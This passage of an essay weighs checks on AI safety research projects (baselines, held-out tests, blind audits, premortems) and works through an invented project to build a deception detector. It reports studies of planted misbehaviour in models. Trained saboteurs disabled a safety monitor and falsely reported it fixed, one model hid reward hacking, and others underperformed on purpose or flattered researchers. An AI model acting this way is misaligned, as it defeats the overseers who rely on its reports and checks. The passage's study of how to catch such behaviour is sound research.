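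OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. Georgetown Law found that, as of July 2025, the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged for outsiders to verify them.

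### Writing down the link

The easiest check is for the team to write down, at the start of a project, the assumption that connects its proxy to its real goal and a result that would refute that assumption. In interpretability, for example, several tools had helped AI agents discover behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and people hoped the same tools would help explain behaviours nobody had planted.

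In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested that hope. They collected thousands of odd behaviours, mostly from real conversations, and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma 3 misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the program only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused the mistake.

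A separate AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved the predictions, even after the researchers had another model optimize overnight how the agent used them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest this is because the cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, whereas a planted behaviour tends to stand out because it shows up inside the model as something absent from the prompt.

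They also described the weakness of their own test. Anyone who has the model can run the edit, so predicting the result is useful only as a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it silently suspected a test. They say the proxy is good only to the extent that the causes prompt edits can reveal overlap with the causes people need the tools for. Because they stated this assumption, critics know what to dispute. Similarly, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls its audits "only proxies" and says that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

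Writing down an assumption takes perhaps an hour, but people can only write down the assumptions they notice. Kasper's engineers were so sure of their gap-setting mechanism that they probably would not have listed it as an assumption.

### Predicting the results

Next, each member of the team records what they expect the main experiment to show. The usual argument for this is that it guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew a result all along, but the evidence for that argument is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a classic 1975 experiment on the bias. One succeeded and two failed. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that Hartmut Blank and colleagues now question whether recording predictions protects researchers from the bias at all.

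A better reason to record predictions is that they contain information. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed forecasts for 100 research projects. People overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted the results quite well. Experts in the field were no more accurate than others, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. A team that records its predictions can find out how optimistic it usually is. A large surprise is also a reason to ask whether the team has misunderstood its problem, and it is harder to explain away if people have written down what they expected.

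A **registered report** takes this further. A journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has seen the results. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt, but the gap is so large that ordinary papers probably leave out many failures.

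The format makes the team wait for reviewers before starting work. It stops people from changing their test to suit the results, but that doesn't help a team that has committed to the wrong test.

### Simple baselines

A team with a promising result should then ask how well a much simpler method would have done. The sparse autoencoder studies showed how much this comparison can matter, and Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give another example in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An AI investigator then had ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour.

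With only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. When it could also read summaries of conversations generated by the auditing tool Petri, it succeeded in 30.9%. Without the chat-only result for comparison, 30.9% might have looked like a respectable start for a new tool. The best result, 58%, came when a helper model wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue.

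Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them alone but didn't help the investigator. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions, which were closely related to the hidden behaviour of writing code that passes only the given tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Testing whether a tool finds relevant evidence had been a proxy for testing whether it helps someone reach the right conclusion.

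Baselines can also show that a success is weaker evidence for a method than it seemed. Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activity in words, had helped researchers explain four strange behaviours. In one, a model replied in Russian to a question in English because its training data had paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess all four causes from descriptions of the behaviours alone.

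The main drawback of comparing a method with baselines is the effort it takes, because a comparison shows little if nobody has tried to make the baseline work. A method can also beat every baseline on a task that has nothing to do with the goal.

### Tests that other people choose

Teams that choose their own test tend to choose one that suits their method, often without realizing it. Asking someone else to choose the test avoids this, as long as the team doesn't see it while developing the method.

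In AuditBench, tools that read or change a model's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had relatively mild training against confessing it. When the training against confessing was stronger, the investigator's success rate was almost 4 points lower with the same tools than with ordinary chat. A team that had tested only the first type would have measured a real improvement but wrongly expected it to carry over to the models that matter most. Karvonen and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a method gained 35 points when researchers had planted hints in the prompts but only 2 points on more general questions.

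Once a team has seen its score on a held-out test and adjusted its method, the test is no longer held out, and somebody has to make a new one. One test may also be too few, as the August 2026 study of automated research showed with its hidden benchmark for prompt injection. In the worst case, an outsider chooses the test but has read the same papers as the team, and picks the test the team would have picked.

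### Blind auditing exercises

A **blind auditing exercise** tests an organization's whole procedure. One group plants a fault in a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated it found the hidden objective. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

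*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Anthropic's own release process. The researchers trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one model made the monitor's detection functions return empty lists and wrote that the problem was fixed. The researchers mixed these models with two harmless ones and ran a light version of the company's usual audit, which produced about 2,100 conversations per model. A researcher who normally helps run the real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

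He got all five models right. Random guessing would do that about 3% of the time, but he also found clear examples of sabotage for all three, which is better evidence.

On its own, the automated auditor caught only one of them. It had flagged nearly all the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost when it averaged the scores and summarized thousands of conversations, many of them erratic in other ways. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations. OpenAI's testers had likewise noticed something that the company's overall figures didn't show.

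These saboteurs were in some ways easy to catch, because they had no training in hiding what they did and sometimes sabotaged ordinary coding tasks too. But the two harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the averages less useful than usual.

Exercises like this take a lot of resources, and people, unlike AI investigators, can't repeat one after they have learned the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours in 2025. However, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor finds can depend on the context people give it. The natural behaviours on which the interpretability tools failed also suggest that unplanned faults can look quite different from planted ones.

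### Imagining failure in advance

Before a major commitment, such as a new project or a release, a team can hold a **premortem**. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has failed badly. Each person writes down possible reasons alone, and then the team shares them in turn. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), the psychologist Gary Klein argues that this makes it safe for people to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. In one of his examples, a previously silent member of a military software project pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field.

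The evidence for premortems is mixed and often overstated. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened, but it didn't check whether the reasons were any good. Collins, in *The premortem*, identifies this study as the source of the popular claim that imagining failure makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome.

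Collins also describes two more direct tests. In 2010, Elizabeth Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages. In 2016, Gallop and Bischoff randomly assigned 101 experienced managers and engineers to teams and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel of experts, who didn't know which method each team had used, judged that the premortem teams had found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also found more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project.

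Other results are less encouraging. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) report four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. A premortem made participants less overconfident, but they blamed their imagined failures more on bad luck and other things outside their control, and they did no more to improve their results than participants who hadn't done one. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried a related exercise and couldn't reproduce an earlier finding that students judge their exam prospects more realistically after listing reasons they might do badly.

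In the favourable torpedo study, teams examined somebody else's plan, while participants in the unfavourable studies mostly worked alone and imagined their own failures. That may explain the different results, though nobody seems to have tested it. A research team could allow for this by inviting people from other projects and asking for at least one reason for failure that would be the team's own fault. The exercise takes only an hour, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is uncertain.

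### Stopping dates and dissent

A team that decides whether to continue only after the results arrive can easily find a reason to go on. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students put more money into a failing division of a company if they had chosen to invest in it themselves. Setting a deadline in advance, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team does, makes this harder, but only if the project has to reach a specific result by then. A team can still choose a result that is too easy, and any fixed deadline will end some projects just before they would have worked. There is little direct evidence on whether such deadlines improve research.

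Outsiders and dissenters are the most direct protection against an error of the third kind because they can question the problem itself. *Dialectical Decision Theory* proposes organized disagreement to reduce such errors. But dissenters need a say in the decision, not just a chance to speak. When OpenAI's testers raised objections and Kasper's customers complained, the people in charge already had an explanation for why the objections didn't matter.

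A reasonable compromise is to let a dissenter require one further test, which the dissenter helps to design. A veto would go too far, since most doubts are probably wrong. The test takes days instead of months and makes both sides say what they expect. This approach works badly if the organization filters what outsiders see, or if those outsiders share its framing of the problem.

Adding checks can also make matters worse. Argyris (1982) describes a company whose top managers were competing in damaging ways. They introduced a new structure and a new financial information system to solve this. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. A research organization that counts how many checks each project has passed has created another proxy.

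### The checks on an invented project

Suppose a team of four has 26 weeks to build a detector for misleading answers from an AI shopping assistant. The team develops the detector on a thousand factual questions. The baseline is a language model that classifies an answer as misleading or not, given the conversation.

| Week | Check | Cost in person-weeks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the link | 0.2 | The detector should catch at least 60% of misleading answers in real use; under 40% would refute the assumption |
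| 1 | Predict the results | 0.1 | The team's median prediction is 70% |
| 4 | Simple baseline | 2 | On the thousand questions, the detector is right 94% of the time and the baseline 88% |
| 8 and 13 | Tests chosen by others | 5 | The detector catches 38% in week 8 and an improved version catches 57% in week 13 |
| 14 | Blind audit | 4 | An auditor with the detector finds three planted faults, and one without it finds two |
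| 15 | Premortem | 0.1 | Someone points out that there will be too many false alarms |
| 16 | Stopping date | 0 | The detector had to beat the baseline by 10 points, and does |
| 16 | Outside review | 0.6 | The reviewer requires a trial with the staff who will read the warnings |

The project looks like a success until week 8, when another group supplies 200 misleading answers and 200 honest ones from real shopping conversations. When its threshold is set to wrongly flag 2 of the honest answers, the detector catches 76 of the misleading ones (38%). The baseline catches 84 (42%). The 4-point gap could easily be chance, but the detector is clearly no better than the baseline and is far below the 70% the team predicted.

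Of the 200 misleading answers, 80 contain a false statement, and the detector catches 64 of them. The other 120 are literally true but leave out something important, such as a cheaper version of the same product, and the detector catches only 12 of those. The team called it a deception detector, but it is only good at detecting false statements.

The team now trains the detector on omissions too. On 200 fresh misleading answers in week 13, the new version catches 57% and the baseline 43%, a 14-point gap that meets the 10-point target from week 1. The difference of one model in the blind audit proves little by itself.

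The premortem matters more. One member imagines that the staff stopped reading the warnings, and the team works out how many warnings they would get. If 1 answer in 500 is misleading, 100,000 answers include 200 misleading ones, of which the detector catches 114. It also flags 1% of the 99,800 honest answers, which is 998, so only about 1 warning in 10 is genuine. The 1% rate is a very rough estimate based on two false alarms in 200, and the real rate could be two or three times as high. The outside reviewer therefore asks for a trial to see whether the staff keep reading the warnings.

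The checks took 12 of the project's 104 person-weeks. Without them, the team might have spent weeks 8 to 26, or 72 person-weeks, raising its score from 94% to 97%. Checks that always caught such a mistake by week 8 would save time overall if more than one team in six made it. If they caught it half the time, more than one team in three would have to make it.

### Does constant review kill exploratory work?

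Exploratory research often has no clear link to a goal at first. Richard Ngo objected that Google DeepMind's procedure would prevent breakthroughs, and the same objection applies to these checks.

Whether a review saves work depends on how well it separates good projects from bad ones. Suppose 1 exploratory project in 20 will eventually produce something important, and each takes 26 weeks. Without reviews, an organization needs 520 weeks of work for each important result. Suppose instead that it reviews every project after 4 weeks and stops 80% of the bad ones but also 40% of the good ones. It loses many good projects, but the time it saves lets it start more, and each important result takes only about 295 weeks. If the review still stops 80% of the bad projects, it increases the work per important result only when it stops more than about two thirds of the good ones. If the reviewers can't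 tell good projects from bad and stop 80% of both, each important result takes 840 weeks.

So the objection is right when reviewers are guessing, as they may well be in the first weeks of an unusual project. The calculation also assumes that the organization has plenty of equally good ideas waiting, and that people will still propose strange ones when they know a review is coming.

There is some evidence that planning research in advance doesn't make it duller. In 2021, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues asked 353 researchers to rate registered reports and comparable ordinary papers. The registered reports scored clearly higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity. But these studies had a hypothesis to test, and researchers who are still looking for one have nothing to register.

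It makes sense, then, to add checks as a project develops. Someone exploring for a few weeks needs only a date and a sentence about what they are curious about. Baselines and outside tests become necessary when the team wants others to believe a result, and blind audits when people will rely on it. Leaving teams alone doesn't guarantee exploration either. Henderson and Clark found that firms with a settled design put their effort into improving its components, and suggest that learning about a new architecture may need explicit attention from managers. Kasper's engineers made better contact aligners every year, even though excessive review wasn't holding back exploratory work there.
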